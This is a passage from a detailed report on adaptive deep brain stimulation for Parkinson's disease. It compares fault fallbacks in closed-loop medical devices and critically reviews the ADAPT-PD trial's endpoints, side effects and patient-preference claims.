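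### Alerting the user and handing back control

The FDA gives an example of a good fallback for a device that delivers a drug automatically. If the sensor disconnects, the device can switch to open-loop delivery at a preset level. It should tell the user why it switched, how much of the drug it has delivered, how the patient's vital signs have changed and how to fix the problem.

Before resuming automatic control, the device should prompt the user to report any extra treatment given while that control was off. Otherwise the algorithm could add a full dose to one the patient has already received.

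The device should never make it harder for the user to take over. If a fallback depends on someone responding, the manufacturer should consider how quickly that person can react and whether they have access to the controls. If the instructions rely on the user to recognize a dangerous situation and intervene, the FDA wants test results showing that users can do so.

Most of this advice suits hospitals better than homes. An anesthetist is watching the patient when an alarm sounds, whereas a person with an implant may be asleep with the handset in another room. The FDA also warns that people monitor automatic equipment less carefully once they trust it, and that their skills can fade. It suggests letting users experience failures during training. Someone starting aDBS could easily do a version of this by practicing the pause at the clinic.

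Logs are the other way to find out about a fault. IEC (2020) specified in the final draft of the standard's latest amendment that a device must be able to log its target, its output and the measurements it uses. The manufacturer should choose the resolution and length of the log according to the hazards. The FDA also suggests recording every change of mode, including each switch to a fallback.

By that measure, the ten-minute averages in ADAPT-PD are too coarse for studying faults in single-threshold mode, where each average could cover hundreds of changes in current.

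The FDA recommends that a device's labeling describe its fallback modes, what triggers them and what the user should do. The public BrainSense documents do this for the patient's pause but not for a lost brain signal.

### Whether the rules bind and cover implants

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law. US regulations do require manufacturers to identify hazards, control the risks and check that the controls work. The manufacturer chooses the fallback, subject to the FDA's review.

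The guidance only partly covers implants. When it announced the draft in 2021, the FDA named neurostimulators and pacemakers among the devices that could use closed-loop control. In the final version, the agency says parts of its advice may apply to them, but that they may raise other issues, such as the effects of long-term use. The guidance's five main examples are all for other treatments: anesthesia, breathing support, insulin delivery, and control of blood pressure and temperature.

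IEC 60601-1-10, the main standard for closed-loop controllers, has a similar gap. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the IEC 60601 series does not apply to the implantable parts of active implants. A separate series, ISO 14708, covers those. IEC 60601-1-10 therefore does not directly cover the aDBS algorithm, which runs inside the implant. The FDA partly closes this gap by recommending that manufacturers follow the standard's development procedures or an equivalent method.

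Readers can also mistake the standard's "shall" for a legal requirement. The European edition, published by the Slovenian standards body (SIST, 2008), explains that the word marks what a manufacturer must do to comply with the standard. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations, which gain legal weight when a regulator accepts compliance as evidence that a device meets the law.

IEC 60601-1-10 now carries less weight in Europe. *Closed loop systems*, a guide from the medical device consultancy Johner Institute, explains that the European Union recognized the standard under two older directives, including the one for active implants, but has not yet done so under its current Medical Device Regulation. The regulation puts closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class, and requires devices with programmable electronics to have appropriate means of reducing the risks from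 a single fault. That requirement is binding, but it does not specify fixed stimulation or any other fallback.

The FDA's term for aDBS, "essential performance", also has a specific meaning in the IEC standards. According to VDE, a function is essential performance if losing it, or having it deteriorate too far, would create an unacceptable risk.

### Automated insulin delivery

Among common medical devices, automated insulin systems are the most similar to aDBS. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Before these systems existed, people used the same pumps with a preset background rate, which is the obvious open-loop treatment to return to.

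*Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a 2017 trial protocol, describes a research system in which the insulin pump returns to its preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes if the glucose reading becomes unavailable. The researchers chose this rule to limit both over-delivery and under-delivery of insulin. A later protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, has the same rule and also applies it when the smartphone running the algorithm is out of range or stops working.

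A thirty-minute delay is acceptable because insulin under the skin acts over hours. If a person's preset rate is 1 unit an hour and the algorithm had stopped delivery just before the sensor failed, the delay would leave them half a unit short. If the algorithm had been delivering 3 units an hour, the delay would add one extra unit. The extra unit could matter for a small child, but for many adults it would be a modest, correctable error.

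The designers were more worried about too much insulin, which can cause unconsciousness or seizures. Both systems limit the delivery rate and stop insulin when the glucose reading is 4.3 mmol/L (77 mg/dL) or lower, or is falling quickly. If the algorithm loses contact with the pump but the sensor still works, the pump uses its own rule to stop insulin at low glucose, with a starting threshold of 3.9 mmol/L in the later trial.

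In the 2017 protocol, participants recalibrated the sensor if it read more than 3.0 mmol/L above a finger-stick test. A reading that is too high is the more dangerous error because it leads the algorithm to give too much insulin. By 2019, participants had to recalibrate after an error of that size in either direction.

Stopping insulin is safe only for a limited time, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours without it. A pump that has lost its sensor therefore keeps delivering insulin at the preset rate, which prevents ketoacidosis and is usually too low to cause severe hypoglycemia by itself.

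Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop pump sold in the United States, treated a long period at minimum or maximum insulin delivery as a possible fault. After about two and a half hours at minimum delivery or four hours at maximum, it switched to a conservative fixed rate and prompted the user to check their glucose. If the user did not resolve the problem within 90 minutes, the pump returned to manual mode. Adaptive DBS could use a similar rule, although it would need longer time limits at night, when beta power is normally low for hours.

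Frequent fallbacks can discourage people from using automatic mode. In the 670G's pivotal trial, participants spent a median of about 87% of the time in automatic mode, but ordinary users spent less. Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults for six months and reported in 2020 that time in automatic mode fell from about two-thirds to about half, and that around three in ten stopped using it. Alarms and requests for finger-stick tests were common complaints, and later pumps required much less from users.

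Adaptation ran for more than 97% of the time in ADAPT-PD, which is higher than the insulin figures. High uptime is good for patients only if the signal was usable during that time, and a device that rarely checks for faults will rarely leave automatic mode whether or not the signal is usable.

### Pacemakers

A pacemaker usually works on demand. It senses the heart's own beats and sends a pulse only if the next beat is late. If it registers electrical noise as heartbeats, it withholds its pulses, and a patient who depends on them may lose consciousness within about ten seconds.

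Pacemakers have a fallback for electrical noise called noise reversion. A second natural beat is very unlikely just after the first, so if the device keeps detecting signals in that brief period, they are probably noise. The device then paces at a fixed rate, regardless of what it senses, and returns to pacing on demand when the noise stops. The patient usually gets no immediate alert, but the clinic may find the episode in the device's records.

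Fixed pacing can, rarely, trigger a dangerous rhythm if a pulse arrives while the heart is recovering from a natural beat. Designers accept this risk because a few badly timed pulses are much less likely to kill a patient who depends on pacing than no pulses would be.

A pacemaker may still fail to detect noise that is intermittent or slow enough to resemble a heartbeat, and may then withhold pacing. Before planned exposure to interference, such as surgery with an electric scalpel, clinicians can switch the pacemaker to fixed pacing. Placing a magnet over the chest does the same with most models. Using the magnet is similar to pausing aDBS, but it needs no app or working handset.

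Implanted defibrillators show that one device may need two opposite fallbacks. Their main job is to stop a dangerous rhythm with a strong shock, but they can also pace the heart. A shock triggered by noise is painful and can itself disturb the heart. With most defibrillators, a magnet suspends shocks but leaves pacing unchanged, so staff have to monitor the patient and be ready to use an external defibrillator.

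### Closed-loop spinal cord stimulation

Spinal cord stimulators treat chronic pain with pulses from electrodes near the cord. When a person coughs or bends, the cord moves closer to the electrodes, and a comfortable current can suddenly feel like a jolt. Closed-loop models, such as Saluda's Evoke and Medtronic's Inceptiv, measure how nerve fibers respond to the pulses. Evoke adjusts the next pulse to keep that response near a target.

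The relationship between signal and current is the reverse of the one in BrainSense. A weak nerve response means the stimulation is too weak, so the controller adds current. If the sensing circuit failed and the measured response fell to zero, a controller with no other safeguard would raise the current to its ceiling, whereas a flat signal in BrainSense aDBS would lower it. This comparison is based only on the two control rules, and a real stimulator may have additional checks.

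The fault would also be easier to notice. Patients can usually feel an excessive current in the spinal cord at once, and they have a remote control to reduce or stop it. Stopping lets the pain return, which can be very unpleasant but is rarely an emergency. The same hardware can also deliver fixed stimulation in open-loop mode, as it did for half the patients in Evoke's main trial. A sensible automatic fallback would be a fixed current below the level that causes discomfort during sudden movement, even if that relieved less pain.

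### Responsive stimulation for epilepsy

The FDA approved NeuroPace's RNS System in 2013 for some adults with drug-resistant focal epilepsy. The device sits in the skull and monitors brain activity near where seizures start. When it detects a pattern the clinician has selected, it sends a short burst of pulses. These bursts typically total only minutes a day.

The device delivers no stimulation for most of the day, so a sensing failure may look like a day with little seizure activity. If a lead breaks or the patient's seizure pattern changes, the implant may miss the activity and send no pulses. It does not need to enter a separate mode, and the patient may feel no difference until the next seizure. The best evidence of a problem is in the recordings the patient uploads from home, where a clinician could notice a sudden drop in detections.

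Seizures can be fatal, so this is a serious limitation. But patients normally keep taking medication alongside the stimulation, and the benefit of stimulation tends to build up over months and years. A few missed bursts are therefore unlikely to do as much harm as a few missed heartbeats. False detections are usually tolerable too, since most patients can't feel the bursts.

The RNS implant's designers chose to have it deliver no stimulation when its signal fails. Medtronic sells a DBS treatment for epilepsy that stimulates the thalamus on a fixed schedule without sensing seizures. An RNS implant could in principle switch to scheduled bursts when its signal failed, but the patient would then receive a treatment that nobody had tuned for them. By contrast, most Parkinson's patients starting aDBS have already lived with fixed stimulation.

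The four kinds of device answer the same questions as follows.

| Device | What triggers the change | What it then delivers | Who finds out | How automatic control restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin pump | Missing glucose readings or a lost connection | The preset insulin rate | The user, through alerts | When the connection returns; some pumps first ask for a finger-stick test |
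| Pacemaker | Signals too rapid to be heartbeats | Pacing at a fixed rate | Usually the clinic, from stored records | Automatically, when the noise stops |
| Closed-loop spinal cord stimulator | The patient or clinician changes the settings | Fixed stimulation, or none | The patient, who can often feel a fault | The patient or clinician selects a closed-loop program |
| Responsive epilepsy stimulator | No separate trigger; the device fails to detect a seizure pattern | No stimulation | The clinician, from recordings | At the next successful detection |

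### AlphaDBS

Newronika's AlphaDBS, which is approved in Europe but still in trials in the United States, also adjusts stimulation using beta power. However, it has no thresholds that switch the current up or down. Instead, the current is proportional to the signal. In simplified form, if *B* is the beta reading and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the low and high ends of the patient's usual range, then

amplitude = lower limit + (upper limit − lower limit) × (*B* − *B*₀) / (*B*₁ − *B*₀),

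with the result kept between the two limits.

Suppose the stimulation limits are 1.5 and 2.5 mA and the patient's readings usually range from 100 to 200. A reading of 150 gives 2.0 mA. If an artifact adds 20 to that reading, the current rises to 2.2 mA. In BrainSense's dual-threshold mode, with thresholds at 100 and 200, the same artifact would not change the current, because 170 is still in the hold zone.

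The comparison reverses if the true reading is 185. The artifact would raise it to 205, and the proportional current would rise by only 0.15 mA, from 2.35 mA to its limit of 2.5 mA. The dual-threshold controller would keep adding current as long as the reading stayed high, even if it had started at 1.5 mA. A proportional rule therefore responds to small errors more often but is less likely to turn one into a large change.

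A completely flat signal would put the current at its lower limit under either rule. AlphaDBS therefore needs a separate fault detector as much as BrainSense does, unless the lower limit is an adequate fallback.

### A research system that follows each step

In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking*, Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2025) used Medtronic's Summit RC+S research implant to change stimulation during every step. The study has the same amplitude limits as the 2026 gait trial, *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, and is probably an earlier report of the same work, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

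The researchers implanted electrodes in the globus pallidus and over the movement areas of the cortex in five people with Parkinson's disease and walking problems. For each side of the brain, they searched for the recording site and frequency band that best revealed when the opposite leg was swinging forward. A classifier in the implant then labeled the signal "swing" or "not swing", and the implant changed the current within 100 to 500 milliseconds.

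The amplitude stayed between 0.5 and 1.0 times the patient's clinically optimized setting. Halving the amplitude, with the other settings unchanged, cuts the energy to a quarter. Classifier errors could raise or lower the current at the wrong time, but they could not raise it above a strength the patient already tolerated or switch it off.

The classifier sometimes detected leg swings as shorter or longer than they were, and stimulation during swing was on average only 18.6% higher relative to chance. Of 19 comparisons between testing periods, seven showed moderate differences in signal power and five showed large ones. Louie and colleagues emphasize that the readings still overlapped considerably, but a threshold that worked well in one session could easily have become less accurate in the next.

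Three of the five patients then tried two versions at home, each for eight to ten days, as well as cDBS. During the swing, the current rose to full strength in the ramp-up version, which was otherwise at half strength, and fell to half strength in the ramp-down version, which was otherwise at full strength.

If the classifier stopped recognizing steps and stayed in the "not swing" state, the ramp-up version would keep stimulation at half the usual amplitude, while the ramp-down version would keep it at the full clinical setting. The ramp-down version therefore has a kind of built-in fallback to cDBS, but only for this type of failure. A classifier stuck in the "swing" state would reverse the two outcomes.

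With ramp-up stimulation, patients had 4.35 times the odds of reporting fewer falls than with cDBS. Ramp-down stimulation, which has the safer resting state, had no significant effect. However, one of the three patients never fell under any condition, so the result comes from two people, one of whom had more freezing episodes with both ramp-up and ramp-down.

There was also some evidence of undertreatment. The odds of patients reporting an improvement in rigidity were much lower on either adaptive version than on cDBS, at 0.114 for ramp-up and 0.038 for ramp-down. This difference came mainly from one patient, who felt consistently better on cDBS, while the other two gave stable ratings throughout. The finding is too limited to show that half the usual amplitude is generally too low, but it does show that a limit can be safe enough for a short study and still leave someone stiffer than before.

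### Matching the fallback to the danger

The best fallback for these devices depends mainly on whether too little or too much treatment does more harm. A pacemaker paces when the signal is unclear because a missing pulse can kill. A defibrillator should require a clearer signal before acting because a false shock hurts. Too much or too little insulin is dangerous, so the pump returns to a moderate rate and stops delivery when there is good evidence that glucose is too low.

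The speed of the harm determines how much the device has to do by itself. If a fault becomes harmful after time *H*, and a person needs time *N* to notice it and time *R* to respond, relying on that person is safe only if

*N* + *R* < *H*.

For someone who depends on a pacemaker, *H* is about ten seconds, so the device must respond automatically. For an insulin pump, *H* may be several hours, which leaves time for an alarm and a finger-stick test. For a spinal cord stimulator, *N* is often close to zero because the patient feels the fault.

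Hospital treatments that raise blood pressure are closer to the pacemaker, because their drugs wear off within minutes and a patient in shock can deteriorate just as quickly. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review, argues that safety evaluations should look beyond average performance and test whether the system detects faults, how it behaves as the signal gets worse, how it recovers and whether staff can safely take over. It adds that a lost pressure reading, an unstable algorithm and a slow pump can all cause the same fall in blood pressure, although each needs a different repair.

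aDBS for Parkinson's disease is between the insulin pump and the pacemaker. When stimulation stops, tremor often returns within minutes, but other symptoms can take hours to reach their worst. An implant therefore has time to check a suspicious signal for a minute or two before changing the treatment. It should not wait for the patient to notice, because the patient may be asleep.

Since both too little and too much current can cause harm, a moderate fixed current is a better fallback than either limit for most patients. It would usually be the setting they had before aDBS, provided someone has tested it recently. The exception is a patient for whom too much current is clearly worse than too little, or the reverse. Someone with severe tremor and little dyskinesia might do better with a fallback near the upper limit, while someone who gets violent dyskinesia might need one near the lower limit.

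The fallback could also be set to the patient's average current over the previous week or two, which would keep it up to date as the disease and medication changed. For the Tokyo patient, this would have avoided a sudden drop to his old, lower setting. But the average could include days when the signal was already faulty, so a clinician would have to check it before the implant could use it.

The implant needs a rule for when to resume aDBS after a fallback. If it resumed as soon as the signal looked normal, a loose connection could make the treatment switch back and forth all day. The implant could require several minutes of clean signal first, and if the fault kept returning, stay on fixed stimulation until a clinician had checked it. A pacemaker has to return to demand pacing sooner, because every unnecessary pulse carries a small risk. For a patient who is reasonably well on fixed stimulation,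 an extra day without adaptation usually does little harm.

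## What the ADAPT-PD trial showed about adaptive against fixed stimulation

How much a patient loses by returning to fixed stimulation depends on how much aDBS was helping. The main evidence comes from ADAPT-PD, which enrolled 85 people at ten centers, seven in the United States and one each in Canada, France and the Netherlands. All were already stable on cDBS. On average, they were 62 years old and had lived with Parkinson's disease for 12 years.

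### How the trial compared the treatments

After about a month on cDBS and up to two months of aDBS setup and adjustment, participants entered the evaluation phase. They used each acceptable mode for 30 days, in random order if both were acceptable. They could then choose a mode and stay on it for about ten more months.

An acceptable mode had to match cDBS without side effects that significantly interfered with the person's functioning. Participants did not know which adaptive mode they had until the end of the evaluation phase, but they knew it was adaptive, and cDBS always came first. Randomization therefore helps compare the two adaptive modes, but not aDBS with cDBS. The trial's main paper, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), appeared in *JAMA Neurology* with the subtitle "A Nonrandomized Clinical Trial".

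The main measure was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, taken from a diary that participants kept at home for at least three consecutive days in each period. Every half hour, they noted whether they were asleep, "off" or "on", and whether they had troublesome dyskinesia.

### From 85 participants to 60

Twenty-five people left before the evaluation phase.

| Point in the trial | Participants remaining | Reasons for leaving since the previous point |
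|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | 85 | |
| End of cDBS baseline | 70 | Failed signal screening (10), other reasons (5) |
| End of first aDBS setup | 68 | Treatment for hallucinations (1), concern for the participant's well-being (1) |
| Start of evaluation | 60 | No usable signal or setup impossible (2), travel and other practical problems (4), did worse on aDBS (2) |

All 60 finished the evaluation phase. Of these, 43 had two acceptable modes, 12 used only dual-threshold mode and five used only single-threshold mode.

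The main results cover even fewer people because they come only from the primary cohort of 68 participants, whose leads stimulated evenly in all directions. Of these, 45 reached the evaluation phase, where 40 used dual-threshold mode and 35 used single-threshold mode. The other 17 people in the trial had directional stimulation, and adding their results barely changed the success rates.

### The results

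A participant counted as a success if their daily "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia fell by less than two hours from their own cDBS baseline.

| Result | Single-threshold | Dual-threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 40 |
| Success rate | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| Lower confidence limit | 59.4% | 75.6% |
| Success rate including people who had found the mode unacceptable | 64.2% | 79.1% |
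| Lower confidence limit for that rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| "On" time without troublesome dyskinesia, cDBS to aDBS | 12.2 to 12.9 hours | 12.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Average change | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| "Off" time, cDBS to aDBS | 2.8 to 2.1 hours | 2.8 to 1.3 hours |

The definition of success is lenient because it counts participants who avoided a large loss of good hours on aDBS, whether or not they improved. Someone with 12.3 good hours a day on cDBS would have counted as a success with 10.4 on aDBS. That loss is almost twice the one-hour daily gain that the FDA regards as clinically significant.

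The success rate also depends on who is counted. During adjustment, eight of the 43 people set up in single-threshold mode found it unacceptable, as did six of the 46 set up in dual-threshold mode. Leaving them out gives the rate for people who have already tried aDBS and found that it suits them. A patient deciding whether to try it needs the lower rates that include them, 64.2% for single-threshold mode and 79.1% for dual-threshold mode. If the people for whom clinicians could not set up a mode also count as failures, the rates fall to about 56% and 74%.

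The average changes are more encouraging, at least for dual-threshold mode, where the 1.3-hour gain and the 1.6-hour reduction in "off" time both exceeded the one-hour mark. Based on the standard errors, the 95% range for that gain is roughly 0.3 to 2.3 hours. For single-threshold mode, the range runs from a loss of about 0.6 hours to a gain of 1.8 hours, so the diary data are compatible with no benefit.

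The trial's second aim was to save energy. Both adaptive modes delivered less current on average than cDBS, but sensing and computing also drain the battery. In the typical participant, dual-threshold mode extended battery life by 5% a year compared with cDBS, while single-threshold mode shortened it by 4%, partly because it has to sample the signal more often.

### Why the original endpoint failed

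Before the trial used a two-hour margin, its threshold for success was each participant's cDBS baseline minus one standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary across a group). Medtronic planned to test whether more than half of participants beat that threshold.

The planned exact binomial test assumes that participants' results are independent and that each participant has the same chance of passing. But the standard deviation came from the trial's own data, so one participant's result could change whether another passed. The FDA concluded that this violated two of the test's assumptions and made a false positive more likely when the changes in "on" time were skewed, as they were in single-threshold mode.

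The success rate can rise even when the treatment does more harm. Suppose the standard deviation is that of the changes in "on" time, and that five of ten participants have no change while the other five each lose two hours. The standard deviation is about 1.05 hours, so the five who lost two hours fail and the success rate is 50%. If one of those five loses ten hours instead, the standard deviation rises to about 3.05 hours, the four who lost two hours pass, and the success rate rises to 90%.

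The same rule has a more general problem, because at least half of any set of numbers lies at or above the average minus one standard deviation. A mode that left average "on" time unchanged could therefore hardly have fallen below the 50% goal, however many people it made worse.

The two-hour margin was also stricter than the original it replaced, since the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly three and a half hours. But the FDA discovered the problem while reviewing Medtronic's application, after the trial had produced its results. A formal test can confirm a claim only if researchers specify the claim before they see the data, so the FDA treated the success rates as descriptive. The energy comparison could not be formally tested either, because the plan allowed that test only after a positive result on the main endpoint.

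Despite this, both the FDA's conclusions and the *JAMA Neurology* paper describe the endpoint as met. The observed rates did exceed 50%, and the paper's abstract says the threshold was post hoc. But "met" still suggests that the trial passed a test, and no valid test took place. For single-threshold mode, the lower confidence limit also drops below 50% when the people who had found the mode unacceptable are included.

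### What an unblinded comparison in a fixed order cannot show

Participants knew when they filled in the diaries that they had moved from an older treatment to a new one. Hope alone can change how people with Parkinson's disease feel and move, and whether they record a borderline half hour as "on" or "off". ADAPT-PD had no group that received cDBS while believing it was aDBS, so the trial cannot separate these effects from the effect of the algorithm.

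Because aDBS always came second, its apparent benefit could have other explanations. People may join a trial during a bad spell and then drift back to normal, which would make the second treatment look better. The effects of the first treatment may also carry over into the second. The trial could have checked for these patterns by giving half its participants aDBS first.

Programming is another possible source of bias. Clinicians spent up to two months refining aDBS, while the cDBS settings stayed as they were. Some participants might have improved if a specialist had spent as long refining their fixed settings. However, every participant was supposed to be stable and doing well on cDBS before joining, which left less room for easy improvements.

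Other measurements offer little support for the diary results. Participants wore a motion-sensing watch, but its scores did not correlate with the trial's standard measures. The FDA suggests that the watch may have missed small changes, or symptoms in the feet and the other hand. Average scores for speech, sleep and quality of life barely changed, but participants' symptoms were already well controlled, so these scales may have had little room to show an improvement.

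The comparison between the two adaptive modes is more trustworthy, because participants didn't know which one they had. The abstract in *JAMA Neurology* reports no difference in success rates between the modes. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, a 2026 overview of the trial, reports that the 28 people who tried both were almost evenly split: 11 preferred dual-threshold mode, ten preferred single-threshold mode, six had no preference and one didn't know. Dual-threshold mode had the larger average gain in "on" time, but the two averages come from partly different groups.

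In the same overview, Medtronic acknowledges that it cannot conclude that aDBS is superior to cDBS. The investigators gave a conference abstract a similarly cautious title, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, which is a fair summary of the diary evidence.

### Side effects

The proportion of participants with a side effect that investigators linked to stimulation rose from 4.7% during the cDBS baseline to 55.7% during aDBS setup, then fell to about 28% and stayed there.

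These percentages exaggerate the difference between the treatments. During the baseline period, participants were on settings that clinicians had already refined and were leaving alone, whereas during setup clinicians were deliberately testing new limits and thresholds on the same people. Any reprogramming of DBS can cause temporary dyskinesia or let symptoms return, and the trial recorded an adverse event whenever a participant's complaint led to an adjustment. It would be fairer to compare the first weeks of aDBS with the first weeks of cDBS, but ADAPT-PD did not cover the first weeks of cDBS.

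The phases also differed in length. The last column below gives approximate rates, assuming one month of baseline, two months of setup, one month of evaluation per mode and ten months of follow-up.

| Phase | Participants affected | Events | Events per 100 participant-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDBS baseline | 4 of 85 (4.7%) | 4 | 5 |
| aDBS setup and adjustment | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 75 | 54 |
| aDBS evaluation | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 23 | 22 |
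| Long-term follow-up | 17 of 59 (28.8%) | 24 | 4 |
| Extended access | 15 of 54 (27.8%) | 29 | Length varied |

By this estimate, stimulation-related events were about as frequent during long-term aDBS as during the cDBS baseline. This doesn't prove that the treatments are equally safe, because some people who did badly on aDBS had left and participants saw their clinicians less often. But side effects on aDBS occurred mostly during the setup period, so reading that 28% of people had them on aDBS, compared with 5% on cDBS, would give a patient the wrong impression of life after the first few months.

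The FDA reports conflicting figures for extended access. Its detailed table lists 15 people with 29 events, as above, while its safety conclusions list 12 people (22.2%) with 24 events.

In the evaluation phase, side effects were more common in single-threshold mode than in dual-threshold mode. Medtronic reports that, in the primary cohort, they affected eight of 35 people (22.9%) in single-threshold mode and five of 40 (12.5%) in dual-threshold mode. None of these events was serious.

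The *JAMA Neurology* abstract accurately reports no serious device-related events through long-term follow-up. One participant had a fall and a spinal fracture later, during extended access, and the FDA lists both as serious adverse device events. Falls were the most common adverse event overall, with 88 in 34 people. Investigators judged 93% of them unrelated to the study or the treatment. Their judgment is plausible because falls are common in advanced Parkinson's disease, but without a group on cDBS over the same period, nobody can check whether aDBS changed the rate.

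### Who stayed on aDBS and who went back

At the end of the evaluation phase, 44 of the 45 people in the primary cohort chose to continue with aDBS. In its overview, Medtronic describes this as 98% of patients having "preferred" aDBS over traditional DBS. The company's press release about the paper, *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025), lists patient preference among the things the trial demonstrated.

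Staying is not the same as preferring. Anyone who chose cDBS had to leave the study, while anyone who stayed could still change their mind later. When the trial asked directly, the answers were positive but less lopsided:

| Preference after 30 days | Single-threshold (33 people) | Dual-threshold (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred aDBS | 22 (66.7%) | 28 (70.0%) |
| No preference | 4 (12.1%) | 8 (20.0%) |
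| Preferred cDBS | 7 (21.2%) | 4 (10.0%) |

Of the 60 participants across both cohorts who completed the evaluation phase, six left before extended access began. Three preferred cDBS and one had difficulty traveling. Doctors withdrew the other two, one because aDBS was not controlling symptoms adequately and one because the participant had fallen while on higher stimulation and aDBS was not clearly better than cDBS. Another participant went back to cDBS during extended access.

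After roughly a year, 54 of 60 people (90%) were still on aDBS. This is a strong result for an optional treatment with a familiar alternative, and it is harder to attribute to novelty than a preference after 30 days. Of the 38 people who answered a satisfaction questionnaire at the end of follow-up, 26 were very satisfied and 12 somewhat satisfied, though most of those who disliked aDBS had left by then. Average quality of life stayed close to its cDBS baseline throughout the year.

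A person can reasonably prefer a treatment that doesn't change their quality-of-life score. According to Medtronic, about two-thirds of those who preferred aDBS cited better handling of their symptom fluctuations. But the researchers could not identify in advance who would benefit. In *Trial*, a Cleveland Clinic article about the results, Michal Gostkowski, the neurologist who led the clinic's part in the study, called aDBS "just another tool for patients who need it" and said not every patient will need it.

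### Blinded comparisons

Researchers can blind patients to whether they are receiving cDBS or aDBS, because most people can't feel slow changes in the current. The published blinded comparisons are small, and their results conflict.

The most relevant study used the same Percept PC implant as ADAPT-PD. Hashimoto, Tanimura and Yako (2025), in *A Double-Blind, Cross-Over Pilot Study Comparing Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)*, gave nine patients in Matsumoto, Japan, a month each of aDBS and cDBS in random order. Compared with the period before surgery, daily "off" time fell by 2.9 hours on cDBS and 1.5 hours on aDBS. Eight of the nine patients had a smaller reduction on aDBS. Dyskinesia fell slightly more on aDBS, by 1.4 hours compared with 1.1, but that difference could easily be chance.

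The ADAPT-PD diaries suggest the opposite, and the settings may explain part of the difference. Hashimoto and colleagues set the adaptive current equal to the fixed level or 20% below it, so the algorithm apparently could not raise the current above the fixed level when levodopa wore off. In ADAPT-PD, the upper limit could be higher than the fixed level. The Japanese result may therefore reflect how aDBS was programmed as much as the algorithm itself.

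*Chronic adaptive versus conventional DBS response patterns in Parkinson's disease*, a 2025 preprint, probably reports the same trial, since it also describes nine patients, a four-month wait after surgery and one month on each treatment. Its more elaborate analysis found no statistically significant differences. "On" time still favored cDBS, but the researchers estimated only a 29.4% probability that this advantage was large enough to matter. Troublesome dyskinesia and movement scores tended to favor aDBS. Counting the abstract and the preprint as two negative trials would probably count the same nine people twice.

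Isaias, Marceglia and colleagues tested Newronika's AlphaDBS in a blinded trial, described in the February 2025 preprint *Chronic adaptive versus conventional deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease*. Fifteen patients used adaptive and conventional stimulation at home for two weeks each. They report that 80% of patients benefited more from adaptive stimulation, and that the same proportion chose it without knowing which treatment it was. Those patients then stayed on it for an average of 316 days. This is better evidence of preference than ADAPT-PD's, because the patients could not simply favor the newer option. However, the trial tested a different device, with a proportional controller that adjusts the current every minute.

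*Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment* describes a double-blind test in a clinic with seven people who had Medtronic's Summit RC+S research implant. aDBS and cDBS reduced freezing about equally compared with no stimulation. The researchers also included randomly changing stimulation as a control, which can show whether an improvement depends on following the brain signal or just on varying the current.

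### Pooled results and everyday use

Combining trials has not settled whether aDBS works better than cDBS. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite an analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, in which aDBS appeared to improve movement by about 34% more than cDBS while using 55% less energy. Most such evidence comes from short experiments, some done during surgery, and ADAPT-PD did not find benefits this large in daily life.

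A more recent analysis, *Effectiveness of Adaptive/Closed-loop Deep Brain Stimulation Compared to Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation* (Dagostini, Rech and Fruett, 2026), reached a different conclusion. It pooled movement scores from trials published up to May 2025 and found no significant difference between aDBS and cDBS. It reports that the small studies favored aDBS while ADAPT-PD modestly favored cDBS, with an effect size of 0.36.

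It is unclear which treatment that last figure favors. The FDA's summary gives an average change of 2.6 points in the movement score for dual-threshold mode, with a standard deviation of 7.23. Dividing the change by the standard deviation gives 0.36, so Dagostini and colleagues probably used these numbers. Higher scores on this scale normally mean worse movement, which would favor cDBS, but according to a note below the FDA's table, positive changes indicate an improvement on aDBS. The diary results are more consistent with the note, since "off" time fell, but the table covers many scales that run in different directions, and the note may be wrong for some of them. Until Medtronic or the FDA clarifies the direction, this result should not count as evidence for either treatment.

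The analysis also wrongly treats ADAPT-PD as a randomized comparison of aDBS with cDBS. Its abstract mentions four trials in one sentence and at least six in another.

Reports from ordinary clinics are still scarce. In Berlin, Busch and colleagues asked their eight patients to rate themselves repeatedly at home during two weeks on each treatment. As a group, the patients reported better overall well-being on aDBS, but the improvement in movement fell just short of statistical significance. Three of the eight clearly improved in both, and six chose to stay on aDBS. These patients also knew which treatment they had. Much as in ADAPT-PD, some patients clearly benefited, others changed little, and more stayed on aDBS than measurably improved.

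Medtronic has completed a randomized trial comparing aDBS and cDBS, with energy use as the main outcome. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial planned for 25 participants at two hospitals in Tokyo, who spent 45 days on each treatment without knowing which they were receiving. It finished in October 2023, and its results appeared in the registry in March 2026. The listed outcomes, energy delivered and the time beta power spent in its target range, do not measure whether patients had more good hours in the day.

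## How much authority doctors and regulators have given the algorithm

Although trials have not shown that aDBS works better than cDBS, the FDA approved it, partly because the algorithm controls so little of the treatment. It determines when and how much the amplitude changes within a range set by a clinician. People make all other decisions about the treatment.

### Who decides what

| Part of the treatment | Who decides | What the algorithm can do |
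|---|---|---|
| Goal | Medtronic chose to control alpha-beta power; the clinician sets the target through the LFP thresholds | Compare each reading with the thresholds |
| Signal | Medtronic limits the choice to 8–30 Hz; the clinician picks the band | Nothing |
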